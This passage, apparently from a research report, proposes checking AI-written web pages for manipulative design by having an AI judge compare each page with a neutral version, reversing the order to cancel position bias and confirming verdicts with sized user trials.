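Direct comparison tends to give more consistent judgements than separate scores. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, a study of whether AI models can judge beauty, eight experts agreed more about the best and worst images when they ranked the images directly than when they scored each one separately. In *WebDevJudge*, AI judges' agreement with experts was more than eight points higher on average when the judges compared two pages than when they scored each page alone.

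For oversight, the second page could be a neutral version of the first with the same content. The judge would then only have to decide whether the original steers people more than the neutral version, and would not need a general standard of manipulation.

On the invented cancellation page, a program could keep all the text and give both buttons the same colour, lettering and size, perhaps 215 by 48 pixels. A language model could do this instead, but someone would need to check that it changed nothing else, since GPT-4o sometimes introduced false information when researchers asked it to repair pages.

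The judge would then see both versions, without labels, and answer a question such as "On which page is someone who wants to cancel more likely to keep the plan by mistake?" Asking which page is better would be riskier, because the judge might choose a page just for the look of its blue button.

The judge should compare the two pages twice, with the order reversed, and the page should fail only if the judge picks the original both times. A judge that always favours the second page would pick the original only once, so the page would pass. A judge that guesses would still fail a fair page 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so it must also be allowed to answer "no difference". Testing pairs of fair pages the same way would measure the false-alarm rate.

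The method should work for a button almost six times the size of its neighbour. If the difference were 10%, the results from Luera and colleagues suggest that the verdict would be close to a guess, but a difference that small would probably also do less harm.

A randomised user trial, as described earlier, could then measure the effect. People's goal of cancelling would define the right answer, as the data table did for charts:

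steering effect = share who fail to cancel on the original page − share who fail on the neutral page

If 98% of people succeed on the neutral page, detecting a fall to 93% would take about 270 people per version, and detecting a fall to 97% would take about 3,800, on the same statistical assumptions as the earlier estimates. The effect might well be that small, since participants in Guo and colleagues' shopping study avoided every false hierarchy. The judge would then be correct that the page favours one button but mistaken that this changes what people do.

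Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the user-trial part of this design when they compared dark patterns with a plain offer. No one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure, in which an AI judge compares an AI-written page with its neutral version and researchers check the verdict with a user trial.

The choice of neutral version would also limit what the procedure can find. Equalising two buttons is simple, but to make a neutral version of a six-page cancellation process, someone has to decide which pages are necessary. The judge would also flag the page that favours keeping someone's photos, so a person would still have to decide whether the steering is justified. If the original page leaves out a cancellation fee, a neutral copy with the same text will leave it out too, so the comparison won't reveal the omission.
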